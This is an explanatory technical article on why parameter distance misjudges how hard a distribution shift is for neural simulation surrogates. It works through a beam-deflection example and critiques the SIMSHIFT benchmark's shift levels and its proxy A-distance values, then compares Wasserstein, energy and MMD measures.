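# Why input-parameter distance misleads about the difficulty of a distribution shift, and how to check a benchmark's shift levels

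## Why equal steps in a parameter are not equally hard for a model

In a parametric shift, the training and test data cover different ranges of an input parameter. For example, an engineer might train a neural surrogate, a network that predicts the result of a numerical simulation from its inputs, on metal sheets 3 to 5 mm thick and then use it on 2 mm sheets. The training range is the source domain and the test range is the target domain. A benchmark with several such tests may label them easy, medium and hard, and the simplest way to assign these labels is by the distance between source and target along the parameter. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark from four engineering simulations, and they warn that differences in input parameters alone can mislead about how hard a shift is for a model. This mismatch has several causes, most of which appear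 in a problem small enough to work by hand.

### A worked example: the deflection of a beam

The bending stiffness of a rectangular beam is proportional to the cube of its thickness t, so its deflection w under a fixed load is proportional to 1/t³. We can combine the other constants and write w = 1000/t³, in arbitrary units. Suppose the source domain runs from t = 3 to t = 5, and a model is trained only on the two ends, where w is 37.0 and 8.0.

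A straight line through those two points falls by 14.5 for every unit of thickness. It predicts a deflection of 51.6 at t = 2, where the true value is 125. At t = 6 it predicts −6.5, which would mean the beam bends upwards against its load, while the true value is 4.6. Both test points lie one unit outside the source range, but the error is 73.4 at t = 2 and 11.1 at t = 6.

Suppose someone builds a benchmark on this beam and sets the shift levels at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units outside the range.

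| Level, by distance | Thickness t | True deflection | Straight-line prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, downwards | 2.5 | 64.0 | 44.3 | 19.7 |
| Medium, downwards | 2 | 125.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 |
| Hard, downwards | 1.5 | 296.3 | 58.8 | 237.5 |
| Easy, upwards | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Medium, upwards | 6 | 4.6 | −6.5 | 11.1 |
| Hard, upwards | 6.5 | 3.6 | −13.8 | 17.4 |

Within each direction, the straight line's error increases with the labelled difficulty. But its error is smaller on the hard upward shift than on the easy downward one.

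A second model fits a straight line to log w against log t. The true relation is also a straight line in those coordinates, since log w = log 1000 − 3 log t, so the two training points determine it and the error is zero at every thickness in the table. The data and the shifts are the same as before, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the shift. A difficulty label on the shift alone can at best describe how hard the shift is for the models that people usually train.

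The straight line is a reasonable simplification of some real networks. A theorem in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) covers two-layer networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Outside the training range, the predictions of such a network quickly converge to a linear function along any direction from the origin, so the network can match only targets that are almost linear there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the success on linear targets to a structural match between the network and the mechanism that generated the data. The log-log fit works on the beam for the same reason. The paper also warns about GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The measured GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so one would expect the network to flatten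 on one side too. The straight line describes the surrogates in SIMSHIFT even less well, because they first pass each parameter through a sine and cosine encoding, and different architectures lose different amounts of accuracy on the same shift.

The order of difficulty also depends on the error measure. As a fraction of the true deflection, the straight line is off by 59% at t = 2 and by 241% at t = 6, which reverses the order given by absolute error. Setinek and colleagues report both kinds of error. Their main score, the normalised root mean squared error (nRMSE), scales each output field by fixed statistics from the source training data, so it keeps the absolute order. Their engineering metrics divide by the true value at each point, so they would give the same order as the percentages.

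### Units and scales

The distance between two simulation inputs depends on the units of their parameters, which are rarely the same. In SIMSHIFT's hot rolling task, where rolls squeeze a heated metal slab into a sheet, the initial thickness runs from 50 to 200 mm, the reduction in thickness from 0.01 to 0.15 as a fraction, and the core and surface temperatures from 900 to 1100 °C. In raw numbers, a change of one degree is about seven times as large as the whole range of the reduction. The heatsink task lists the gap between fins in metres, from 0.0023 to 0.01625. Converting the gap to millimetres would make differences in it count as a thousand times larger in a Euclidean distance, even though the physics stays the same.

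Dividing each parameter by its training range removes the units. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) does this and gives the extrapolation distance as a percentage of the training span. Measuring a step relative to the training range is a real improvement, but it leaves open whether to measure the parameter itself or some function of it. An engineer could defend measuring a beam by its thickness, the logarithm of its thickness, or its stiffness, and each gives a different comparison of the same two shifts. In thickness, the beams at t = 2 and t = 6 are equally far outside the source range. On a logarithmic scale the thin beam is farther out, at 0.41 beyond the edge compared with 0.18 for the thick one. On the scale of t³, which is proportional to stiffness, the thick beam is farther out, at 91 beyond the edge compared with 19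 for the thin one.

### Sensitivity and curvature

Even with agreed units, outputs respond unevenly. For a small step Δ in the parameters p, the output y changes to first order by the Jacobian times the step:

y(p + Δ) ≈ y(p) + J Δ,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter. Steps of equal length produce a large change along one direction of parameter space and almost none along another, and J itself varies from place to place. For the beam it is a single number, −3000/t⁴, which is −37.0 at t = 3 and −4.8 at t = 5. The deflection is nearly eight times as sensitive at the thin end of the source range as at the thick end.

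The straight-line model's error comes from curvature in the response, not from sensitivity alone. The second derivative of the deflection, 12000/t⁵, drops from 49.4 at t = 3 to 3.8 at t = 5. A large change in the output often comes with a large error, as it does here, but a linear model can extrapolate a steep response without error if the response is perfectly straight.

Errors inside the training range may not show which parameters a model is sensitive to. Franck and Li (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics*, trained a surrogate network for nerve-cell voltage on equations with five parameters: two diffusion coefficients, two that set the local reaction, and a time scale. Inside the training ranges, no parameter's correlation with the error exceeded 0.36 in absolute value, so the network looked about equally good everywhere. Outside them,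 it stayed accurate along the reaction and time-scale parameters, and failed mainly because of the size of the diffusion coefficients.

### Changes of regime

Flow past a cylinder depends on the Reynolds number, which is the flow speed times the diameter divided by the viscosity. At low Reynolds numbers the wake behind the cylinder is steady. Above a critical value the cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides and the wake oscillates. This change from a steady state to a regular oscillation is called a Hopf bifurcation. The critical value is 47 according to *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints* (2018), about 46.7 according to *Active learning of data-assimilation closures using Graph Neural Networks* (2023), and near 49 in the simulations of *Surrogate normal-forms for the numerical bifurcation and stability analysis of navier-stokes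 flows* (2025). The 2025 paper covers Reynolds numbers of 20, 40 and 60. The flow is steady at 20 and 40 and oscillates at 60. The two steps are the same size, but only the step from 40 to 60 takes a model trained on steady flow into behaviour that its training data does not contain.

The difficult region can be a small part of the parameter range. *Supervised machine learning of compressible flow past a rotating cylinder* (2026) studies a rapidly rotating cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 1000 to 6000 and finds a bifurcation near 5650. Above it, in the last 7% of the range, the flow becomes intermittent and much more sensitive to small parameter changes.

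SIMSHIFT contains only steady-state problems, but these can change regime too, without any oscillation. The sheet metal in its forming task deforms elastically until the stress at a point reaches 410 MPa, and permanently beyond that. In simple tension, stress then rises with strain at roughly a hundredth of its earlier rate. Plastic strain, one of the fields the surrogate has to predict, is exactly zero below the threshold and positive above it. A parameter step that takes part of the sheet past the threshold therefore produces plastic strain where there was none before.

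Before generating any data, Franck and Li sensibly worked out which parameter values make the resting state of their equations stable and which make it unstable. When it is stable, a strong enough stimulus makes the cell fire a single pulse, and when it is unstable, the cell fires rhythmically. They then placed each training range wholly inside one regime and trained a separate network for each. In the rhythmic range, for example, the parameter b runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and a resting state would become stable again near b = 1. A benchmark designer who increased b in equal steps would eventually cross into the stable regime, but the parameter values alone would not show at which step.

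### Settings that are equivalent, and settings the parameters omit

Parameters can change a lot while the physical behavior stays the same. Doubling the cylinder's diameter and halving the flow speed leaves the Reynolds number unchanged, so the flow is also the same after rescaling lengths and speeds. With a variable load F, the beam's deflection is w = 1000F/t³, so raising t from 3 to 6 and F from 1 to 8 leaves it at 37.0. The difficulty of such a shift again depends on the model. The shift doesn't change the input of a network that takes F/t³, but a network that takes F and t separately has to extrapolate in both.

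A model's error can also rise when the parameter distance is zero. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) tests networks on new initial states while keeping the equation and all its parameters fixed. For the Gray-Scott system, a model of reacting and diffusing chemicals, the networks trained on random perturbations and were tested on starting patterns of lines and blobs. One architecture lost little accuracy on either this system or a companion system, but the error of several others rose substantially on at least one of the two. Some of the transformer networks had already trained badly on the original Gray-Scott data, so their errors on that system are weak evidence of the shift's difficulty. In SIMSHIFT, the initial state cannot change while the parameters stay fixed, because the input parameters completely determine each simulation.

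### Parameters that act together

For the beam with F = 1 and t = 3, doubling the load adds 37.0 to the deflection, and thinning the beam to t = 2 adds 88.0. Doing both adds 213.0, well above the 125.0 total of the two separate increases, because the extra load acts on a more flexible beam. A Euclidean distance combines the two steps but ignores this interaction.

A combination of parameter values can also be new to a model when each value is familiar. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) distinguishes unseen parameter values from new combinations of physical effects that appeared only separately in training. In the second case, every parameter may lie inside its own training range, so checking the parameters one at a time would miss the shift.

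On the hot rolling data, Setinek and colleagues shifted the thickness reduction and the surface temperature together. For every architecture, the gap between source and target error was larger than when they shifted the reduction alone. The joint shift is therefore harder, but the two shifts don't necessarily interact, because their separate effects could add up to the larger gap.

Some parameters cannot change independently. SIMSHIFT's heatsinks are 80 mm wide. Five fins of 3 mm leave four gaps of 16.25 mm, the largest in the dataset, and each additional fin narrows the gaps. A shift in the number of fins is therefore also a shift in gap width, even if it is labeled only as a shift in fin count.

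### Thin data near the edge

There may be few training examples near the edge of a nominal source range. Suppose the beam's source range is still nominally 3 to 5, but the only two training beams have thicknesses 4 and 5. The straight line through them gives 30.9 at t = 2, and the error there grows from 73.4 to 94.1. At t = 6 the error shrinks from 11.1 to 4.3, because the line now follows the flat end of the curve. Both errors change even though the two test points are still the same distance from the nominal range.

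The tasks in SIMSHIFT differ in how evenly their parameters are sampled. For hot rolling and sheet metal forming, Setinek and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over each parameter's range. For the 512 heatsinks, they sampled the ranges non-uniformly. The motor designs come from a genetic algorithm that evaluated 3,196 configurations in search of good trade-offs between mass, cost, losses and other objectives. Such a search tends to crowd its samples around promising designs. The same nominal step can therefore leave a target close to plenty of training data in one task and far from any in another.

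One check that takes little extra work is to test the model just inside the boundary of the training range before testing it outside. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* includes such a test, called "near-walls", which draws one parameter from a thin band next to its minimum or maximum and the rest from anywhere in the training range. If the error is already high in the band, part of the shift's apparent difficulty comes from poor coverage of the source distribution.

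### Direction, and the signed divergence

In the beam table, moving down from a source is far harder than moving up from the same source. Many studies test only one direction. The flow-reactor study reasonably extrapolates only above each parameter's maximum, since values below the minimum may be inadmissible, but its results therefore don't measure the difficulty of downward shifts.

Swapping source and target also changes the error. When the straight line is fitted to beams of thickness 2 and 3, its error at thickness 5 is 146.9. When it is fitted to thicknesses 5 and 6, its error at thickness 3 is 22.3. The test thickness is two units from the edge of the training range in both cases. No symmetric measure can distinguish them, because it gives the same value when source and target are swapped.

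Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, build direction into the definition. Their field is control, where a designer trains a controller on one task and deploys it unchanged on another that differs in, say, mass or stiffness. Write θ for the parameters of a task and J(θ, π) for the performance of controller π on it, with higher values better. Let Π(θ) be the set of controllers that training on θ might produce, for instance with different random seeds. The signed divergence from θ₁ to θ₂ is

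D(θ₁; θ₂) = sup over π in Π(θ₁) of [ J(θ₁, π) − J(θ₂, π) ],

the largest loss of performance that any of those controllers suffers in the move. The idea carries over to surrogates directly. If J is minus the prediction error, the bracket becomes the target error minus the source error, a quantity known as the transfer gap, and the divergence is the largest transfer gap over the seeds.

Their smallest example has one decision and two actions, A and B. The actions give rewards of 10 and 0 on task 1, and 5 and 8 on task 2. The set of controllers contains one that always picks A and one that always picks B. From task 1 to task 2, A's reward falls by 5 and B's rises by 8, so the divergence is 5. From task 2 to task 1, A's reward rises by 5 and B's falls by 8, so the divergence is 8. With a tolerance of 6, a designer can train on task 1 and deploy on task 2, but not the reverse. The Euclidean distance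 between the two reward vectors is the same in both directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either task as the source.

Cho and colleagues also prove that a large change in the system does not always matter. They construct a family of tasks whose transition probabilities at one state differ as much as possible. The signed divergence is still zero throughout the family, because the controllers never visit that state.

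The divergence was measured on two systems. The first was a mass on a spring with a damper, on a grid of 100 stiffness values by 100 damping values, each from 0.1 to 8.0. Every source had 30 controllers, made by adding small random changes to the optimal one. The second was CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, on a 20 by 20 grid with pole lengths from 0.25 to 5 m and cart masses from 0.5 to 10 kg. Five controllers were trained per grid point by reinforcement learning, and each test was averaged over 50 episodes. For a source with a 1.25 m pole and a 1.5 kg cart, the tasks within tolerance extended along the cart-mass axis well beyond the ball allowed by the estimated rate of loss.

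Covering the whole grid takes more sources when round balls replace the true tolerance sets. With the true sets, a greedy search needed 4 sources for the spring system and 31 for CartPole. With the largest valid balls, whose radius the researchers capped, it needed 40 and 95. When the radius came from an estimated rate of loss, as it would in practice, the counts rose to 139 and 229. Part of the jump from 4 to 40 comes from the cap, since true tolerance sets can reach past it, and the rest comes from treating every direction in parameter space alike.

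The measure also has limits. It depends on the controllers used and isn't an intrinsic property of the tasks, so two mirror-image tasks can be far apart for controllers that don't use the symmetry. Like a transfer gap, it measures performance loss relative to the source task, so a controller that performs poorly on both tasks can have a small divergence.

*Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) raises the same objection in another field, the choice of pretrained models for image-and-text tasks. It argues that a symmetric distance may penalise a broad source task for containing mechanisms the target does not need. Similarly, a surrogate trained on thicknesses 2 to 6 does not have to extrapolate when tested on 3 to 5, but one trained on 3 to 5 and tested on 2 to 6 must extrapolate below 3 and above 5.

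### The most damaging shift of a given size

A designer who has fixed the size of a shift still has to choose where to point it. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, look for the direction that does the most harm. They describe a shift by a vector δ. In their experiments its entries change the log-odds of attributes in the data, log-odds being the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A bound on the length of δ defines the set of shifts under consideration, the robustness set. Near the training distribution they approximate the expected loss ℓ by a quadratic:

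E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g and H hold the first and second derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the shift. Both are averages that one can estimate from training-distribution data, without a single example from the target. Finding the maximum of such a quadratic inside a ball is a well-studied problem with fast algorithms.

Thams and colleagues' main experiment used synthetic face images with known attributes and a network that classified gender from the image. The shift had 31 parameters and a maximum length of 2. Over 100 repetitions, the shifts their search found lowered accuracy from 0.912 to 0.874 on average. A rival search, which estimated the loss by reweighting the data directly, found shifts that lowered it only to 0.889, and it took about two seconds per run, while theirs took a hundredth of a second. For one typical result, they also drew 400 random shifts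 of length exactly 2, and all of them lowered accuracy less than the shift their search had found. That shift raised the frequency of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and cut it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%. The classifier apparently relied on these associations. The drop of 3.8 points is modest, but raising the maximum length to 8 increased it to 23 points.

The direction of a shift matters even with a single parameter. In a smaller simulation, the model predicted disease partly from whether a doctor had ordered a laboratory test. A general fall in testing reduced the model's performance more than an equal rise, and a slight rise improved it.

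The method cannot be applied to SIMSHIFT as it stands. It reweights the training distribution, so every shifted distribution covers the same cases as the original in different proportions. SIMSHIFT's source and target regions do not overlap, so no reweighting of the source can produce the target. The finding about size does apply to SIMSHIFT, so the length of a shift is not enough to determine the damage without its direction.

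### When parameter distance is a fair guide

Distance works tolerably well when the response is smooth, source and target share one regime, the units are sensibly scaled and the shift keeps to a fixed direction. Smoothness has a precise counterpart in the control setting. If the dynamics and the rewards change at most in proportion to parameter distance, at rates L_p and L_r, then Cho and colleagues show that the performance of any fixed policy changes at most in proportion too, with the constant

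L_r/(1 − γ) + γ L_p R_max/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The result is a ceiling. It guarantees that a short enough step is safe and does not imply that a long one is hard.

Their experiments fit that reading. Within the balls that their distance rule marked as safe, all 2,780 new test settings of the spring system met the tolerance, as did 4,557 of 4,580 for CartPole. Distance was reliable near the source but wasteful further out. A rough model of difficulty can be good enough for choosing where to train. Cho and several co-authors had earlier chosen training tasks using a model in which loss grows linearly with parameter distance, and reported up to 43 times better sample efficiency than standard training.

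SIMSHIFT moves one dominant parameter per task, on the advice of domain experts. This keeps the comparison along a single axis and makes the order of the test levels plausible, but it doesn't establish how much harder each level is than the last. In the beam table, equal steps downwards multiply the straight line's error by 3.7 and then by 3.2, while equal steps upwards multiply it by 2.1 and then by 1.6. Distance also doesn't make difficulty labels comparable between tasks, so a shift labelled "hard" in one simulation may raise a model's error less than a shift labelled "easy" in another.

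## Measuring how far apart the source and target outputs are

A benchmark designer has to simulate both domains anyway, so can compare their outputs directly. For the beam, this means comparing deflections instead of thicknesses. For SIMSHIFT, it means comparing whole fields of stress, strain or temperature, with hundreds to millions of mesh points per simulation, and there is no obvious way to express the difference between two collections of such fields as a single number. Setinek and colleagues train a network to classify simulations as source or target, then convert its error rate into the proxy A-distance (PAD).

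### From classifier error to PAD

Let ε be the fraction of test simulations that the classifier assigns to the wrong domain. Then

PAD = 2(1 − 2ε).

With two equally large classes, random guessing gives ε = 0.5 and a PAD of 0. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a PAD of 2. Each additional percentage point of error lowers the PAD by 0.04. The error for a given PAD is ε = (2 − PAD)/4.

Suppose the beam's source thicknesses are spread evenly from 3 to 5 and the target thicknesses from 4 to 6. Deflections between 8.0 and 15.6 can come from either domain, and half of each domain lies in that range. The best classifier can only guess on those beams, so it mislabels a quarter of all beams and the PAD is 1. In general, the highest PAD a classifier can reach on balanced classes equals the area between the two probability densities, which is twice the total variation distance. Converting the deflections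 to inches or taking their logarithm leaves this limit at 1, because the same beams remain ambiguous.

The estimate takes seven steps:

1. Pool the simulated output fields of both domains and label each simulation as source or target. Leave out the input parameters, since the shifted one would give the answer away.
2. Balance the classes, for instance by drawing as many source simulations as there are target simulations.
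3. Split the simulations at random into a training set and a test set. All mesh points of one simulation belong on the same side of the split.
4. Train the classifier on the training set.
5. Count its mistakes on the test set to get ε.
6. Convert ε to a PAD.
7. Repeat with other splits and seeds, and report the spread along with the mean.

Apart from the conversion and the repeats, this is a classifier two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out how much the accuracy of such a classifier varies by chance, and their results apply directly to the PAD.

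If source and target had identical output distributions, the accuracy on n test simulations would vary around one half with a variance of 1/(4n), so the PAD would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2/√n. A PAD above about 3.3/√n is therefore evidence of a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. This threshold is 0.15 for 500 test simulations and 0.33 for 100. With identical distributions, half of the PAD estimates would be negative, and rounding these up to zero would raise the average PAD from 0 to 0.08 with 100 test simulations.

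If the domains do differ, the standard error of the PAD is

4 √( ε(1 − ε)/n ).

This covers only the variation from which simulations are in the test set. Retraining the classifier with another seed adds more variation. Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation from training, but four runs on the same 500 test simulations don't amount to 2,000 independent tests.

### The published values

Setinek and colleagues used a PointNet classifier, a network that takes an unordered set of points and so can handle meshes of different sizes. The table gives their PAD for each shift level and, in brackets, the classifier error that the standard formula implies.

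| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.470 (13.3%) | 1.765 (5.9%) | 1.787 (5.3%) |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.622 (34.5%) | 0.929 (26.8%) | 1.123 (21.9%) |
| Electric motor | 0.211 (44.7%) | 0.314 (42.2%) | 0.421 (39.5%) |
| Heatsink | 0.765 (30.9%) | 1.767 (5.8%) | 1.995 (0.1%) |

The PAD rises from easy to hard in all four tasks. If the levels within each task were equally far from the source and differed only by noise, this order would appear in all four tasks about once in 1,300 attempts. The values also differ greatly between tasks. The easy rolling shift has a higher PAD than the hard forming shift, and all three motor shifts have lower PADs than any shift in the other tasks.

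Some of the steps are much less certain. The medium and hard rolling shifts differ by 0.022, or about half a percentage point of classifier error. With 500 test simulations, the standard error would be about 0.04 for each value and about 0.06 for their difference. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 14,000 independent test simulations per level, but the whole rolling dataset has only 5,000. So there is no good evidence that the hard rolling shift moves the outputs further than the medium one.

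The motor's steps look more regular, at 0.103 and 0.107, but the standard error is largest when the classifier is close to guessing. With 500 test simulations, the standard error would be about 0.09 for each motor value and 0.12 for each difference, so neither step would be distinguishable from noise. The first forming step (0.307) would be 2.6 times its standard error, and the first rolling step (0.295) would be four times.

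The test can also miss a shift when the test set is small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size. For the motor's easy shift, which has a PAD of 0.211, the formula gives a probability of 76% with 500 test simulations and 28% with 100.

The heatsink's PAD of 1.995 at the hard level is odd because it implies one mistake in 800 predictions, and the dataset has only 512 heatsinks. Even if the classifier were tested on all of them, a single mistake would give 1.992, and no mistakes would give 2. The value could be an average over several runs, since one mistake across ten runs of 80 test simulations each gives exactly 1.995. It could also come from an error rate averaged over the two classes, or from a classifier that labels several random samples of mesh points from each heatsink. The researchers' appendix on the PAD gives the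 type of classifier, its input and the conversion from test error, but not the size of the test set, the class balance or the number of runs. To reproduce the values or add error bars, a reader would need to get those settings from the code or the researchers.

### Unbalanced classes

Source domains are usually larger than target domains because the surrogate needs the training data. If the target is 10% of the pooled simulations, a classifier that always predicts "source" is wrong only 10% of the time, which gives a PAD of 1.6. If the target is 30%, the same classifier gives a PAD of 0.8. Neither value reflects any difference in the outputs. A benchmark whose harder levels have smaller targets would therefore show a rising PAD even if the classifier learned nothing at any level.

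One remedy is to discard source simulations until the classes are the same size. Another is to compute the error separately for each class and average the two rates, so that a classifier that always gives the same answer has 0% error on one class, 100% on the other, and a PAD of 0. Averaging keeps more of the data, but the trained classifier can still be biased towards the larger class unless the training loss also gives the classes equal weight.

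Judging by the published counts, Setinek and colleagues seem to have balanced the classes in some way. At the medium level, the training sets have 1,919 forming simulations and 1,440 motor simulations, each 60% of its source domain. If the rest of each dataset is the target domain, the targets make up about 20% of the forming data and 25% of the motor data. A classifier that always answered "source" would then give PADs of 1.20 and 1.00, well above the published 0.929 and 0.314. Balanced classes or averaged error rates are a more likely explanation for the lower values than a classifier that does worse than a constant answer, although that is possible.

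Balancing by discarding data leaves few heatsinks to test on. By the same calculation, the medium level has about 116 target heatsinks, so a balanced pool has about 232. If 30% of them go into the test set, one misclassified heatsink changes the PAD by almost 0.06.

### The ceiling at 2

Once the classifier makes no mistakes, the PAD is 2, and moving the target further away can't raise it. Differences in PAD also shrink as it approaches 2. For the heatsinks, the step from medium to hard cuts the implied error from 5.8% to about 0.1%, a factor of nearly 50, but raises the PAD by only 0.228. In the forming task, a similar PAD increase of 0.194 corresponds to a fall in error from only 26.8% to 21.9%.

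This makes a small gap near the top hard to interpret. The medium and hard rolling shifts may be almost equally far from the source, or the classifier's score may be too close to its maximum to show the difference. A better test set would narrow the error bars but not remove the ceiling.

Using the classifier's confidence helps somewhat. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) replaces accuracy with the estimated probability that each sample belongs to one class or the other. The odds from a perfect classifier, multiplied by a known constant, equal the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sample is under one distribution than under the other. Two classifiers that make the same number of mistakes can then receive different scores if one is more confident. But if the two distributions don't overlap, the true likelihood ratio is zero or infinite everywhere,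 so this score can't measure how far apart they are either.

### Domains that do not overlap

SIMSHIFT's source and target regions do not overlap, so a classifier that can recover the shifted parameter from the output can separate the domains without error by comparing that parameter with the boundary between them. The PAD is then 2 at the easy, medium and hard levels.

The beam's thickness is easy to recover from its deflection. Source thicknesses from 3 to 5 give deflections from 8.0 to 37.0. Thicknesses from 2 up to 3 give deflections above 37.0, and thicknesses from just over 5 to 6 give deflections below 8.0. A single threshold separates either target from the source, so the PAD can reach 2 for both. The narrower ranges from 2.5 to 3, from 2 to 2.5 and from 1.5 to 2 could serve as easy, medium and hard levels, but all three also have a PAD of 2 under the best classifier.

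The PAD can reach 2 without any shift. For example, a classifier trained to separate source beams thinner than t = 4 from thicker ones can give a PAD of 2, although a surrogate trained on the whole source range has training data from both groups.

Intermediate values therefore come from the classifier's mistakes, which depend on its design. For example, a crude classifier might assign each beam to the domain whose average deflection is closer. For the thin target, it mislabels the thickest 16% of target beams and no source beams, which gives a PAD of 1.68. For the thick target, it mislabels 31% of source beams and no target beams, which gives 1.37. If the classifier uses the logarithm of the deflection instead, the values become 1.87 and 1.66, even though the beams and domains are the same.

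Lopez-Paz and Oquab also describe a trade-off in choosing the classifier. A flexible classifier can find complicated differences that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer simulations for the test set. In their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units was enough, and making it more flexible brought no significant improvement. Those experiments used Gaussian samples, text and face images, so a similarly small network may not be enough for stress fields on a mesh.

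This helps to explain SIMSHIFT's values. The heatsink shift changes the number of fins, which a person could count in a picture, yet the easy level has an implied error of 31%. The forming shift changes the sheet's thickness, which a person could measure from the mesh coordinates, yet even the hard level has an error of 22%. Either the classifier did not receive the coordinates in a usable form, or it failed to learn from them. According to *noether.data.datasets.cfd.simshift_heatsink.dataset*, Emmi AI's documentation page for software that loads the heatsink data, each stored simulation includes the positions of the mesh elements as well as the velocity, temperature and pressure. The positions give a classifier direct access to the geometry, which it would have to infer if it received only the field values.

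The motor task has 15 varying parameters, while each of the other tasks has four. The source and target domains differ in the range of only one of the 15, and the other 14 change the fields in both domains. A classifier has to detect the effect of that one parameter amid the variation caused by the rest, which may explain the low PADs. The low PADs don't show that the motor shifts are small in absolute terms.

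These PAD values can still be informative. A classifier trained on limited data will confuse more of a target's outputs with source outputs if they closely resemble those at the edge of the source domain, so its error can vary with distance even when a perfect classifier's would not. A fair comparison between levels requires the same classifier, input fields, number of training simulations and class balance at every level. PAD also depends on the widths of the domains. A classifier that can recover the parameter only roughly makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, so a narrow target next to the source will have a lower PAD than a wide one that starts at the same place.

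This is easy to check. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting the classifier's predicted probabilities for individual samples to find where two distributions differ. For a parametric shift, one can plot those probabilities against the shifted parameter. If the predictions switch from source to target at the boundary and the mistakes cluster around it, the classifier has mostly learned to estimate the parameter. If the mistakes are spread over the whole range, other variation in the outputs is hiding the shift.

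The literature on two-sample tests is also of limited help. Those tests were designed to detect whether two distributions differ at all, and researchers evaluate them by how often their results are correct. A designer who builds two domains from separate parameter ranges usually knows in advance that the distributions differ. The designer needs to know how large the difference is, and a test that detects every difference may still rank the differences badly by size.

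### Wasserstein distance

A measure based on distances between outputs avoids the ceiling. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the source outputs to turn their distribution into the target distribution. For two equally large samples of a single quantity, one sorts both samples, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the absolute differences. In general,

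W(P, Q) = inf E|X − Y|,

where X has the source distribution P, Y has the target distribution Q, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them.

When one distribution lies entirely above the other, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between their means. With evenly spread thicknesses, the mean deflection is 17.8 in the source domain, 69.4 for thicknesses from 2 to 3, and 6.1 for thicknesses from 5 to 6. The Wasserstein distances from the source are 51.7 for the thin beams and 11.7 for the thick ones. Both targets can have a PAD of 2, but the thin beams' deflections are more than four times as far from the source. The straight-line model's absolute errors were also larger for the thin beams.

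The distance also distinguishes between levels that share a PAD of 2. It is 31.1 for thicknesses from 2.5 to 3, 72.2 for thicknesses from 2 to 2.5, and 176.7 for thicknesses from 1.5 to 2.

Unlike the limit of the PAD, these distances depend on the scale of the output. If the engineer uses the logarithm of the deflection, the distances for the thin and thick targets become 1.40 and 0.98, so their ratio falls from 4.4 to 1.4. If the engineer records 1000/w, which is proportional to the beam's stiffness, the distances are 51.8 and 99.8, so the thick target is farther. The designer should use the scale on which the benchmark measures prediction errors, and should choose it before looking at the results.

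### Energy distance

The energy distance compares the typical gap between domains with the typical gaps within them:

2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the source and target. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Some software returns its square root, so one should check which version a published number uses.

For the beam, two random deflections differ on average by 8.9 within the source, 27.8 within the thin target and 1.1 within the thick target. The energy distance from the source is 66.7 for the thin target and 13.3 for the thick one, so it ranks the two targets in the same order as the Wasserstein distance. It has no bandwidth or classifier to tune and needs only the distances between pairs of simulations. It depends on the scale of the output for the same reason the Wasserstein distance does.

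### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the distance between two outputs with a similarity, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp( −(x − y)² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them:

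MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The bandwidth σ can change the order of the shifts. With σ = 1000, far larger than any difference between beams, the MMD is almost proportional to the difference between the means, and is 0.052 for the thin target and 0.012 for the thick one. With σ = 0.1, only nearly identical deflections count as similar, so the similarity between source and target is close to zero for both targets, and the MMD depends mainly on how tightly packed each domain is. The thick beams have deflections within 3.4 units of one another, while the thin beams spread over 88 units, so the MMD ranks the thick target as farther from the source, at 0.29 compared with 0.12 for the thin one.

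A common rule sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between the pooled samples. This is reasonable for a single test, but it causes a problem for comparing shift levels because each target changes the pool and therefore σ. A designer can avoid this by computing σ once from the source outputs and using it for every level. Reporting results for a few bandwidths would also show whether the order of the levels depends on σ.

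The table collects the results for the beam. Only the thickness range of the target changes between the two columns.

| Measure of the shift in deflection | Target from 2 to 3 | Target from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PAD, best possible classifier | 2 | 2 |
| PAD, nearest-average classifier | 1.68 | 1.37 |
| Wasserstein distance | 51.7 | 11.7 |
| Wasserstein distance, logarithm of deflection | 1.40 | 0.98 |
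| Wasserstein distance, 1000 divided by deflection | 51.8 | 99.8 |
| Energy distance | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| MMD, σ = 1000 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
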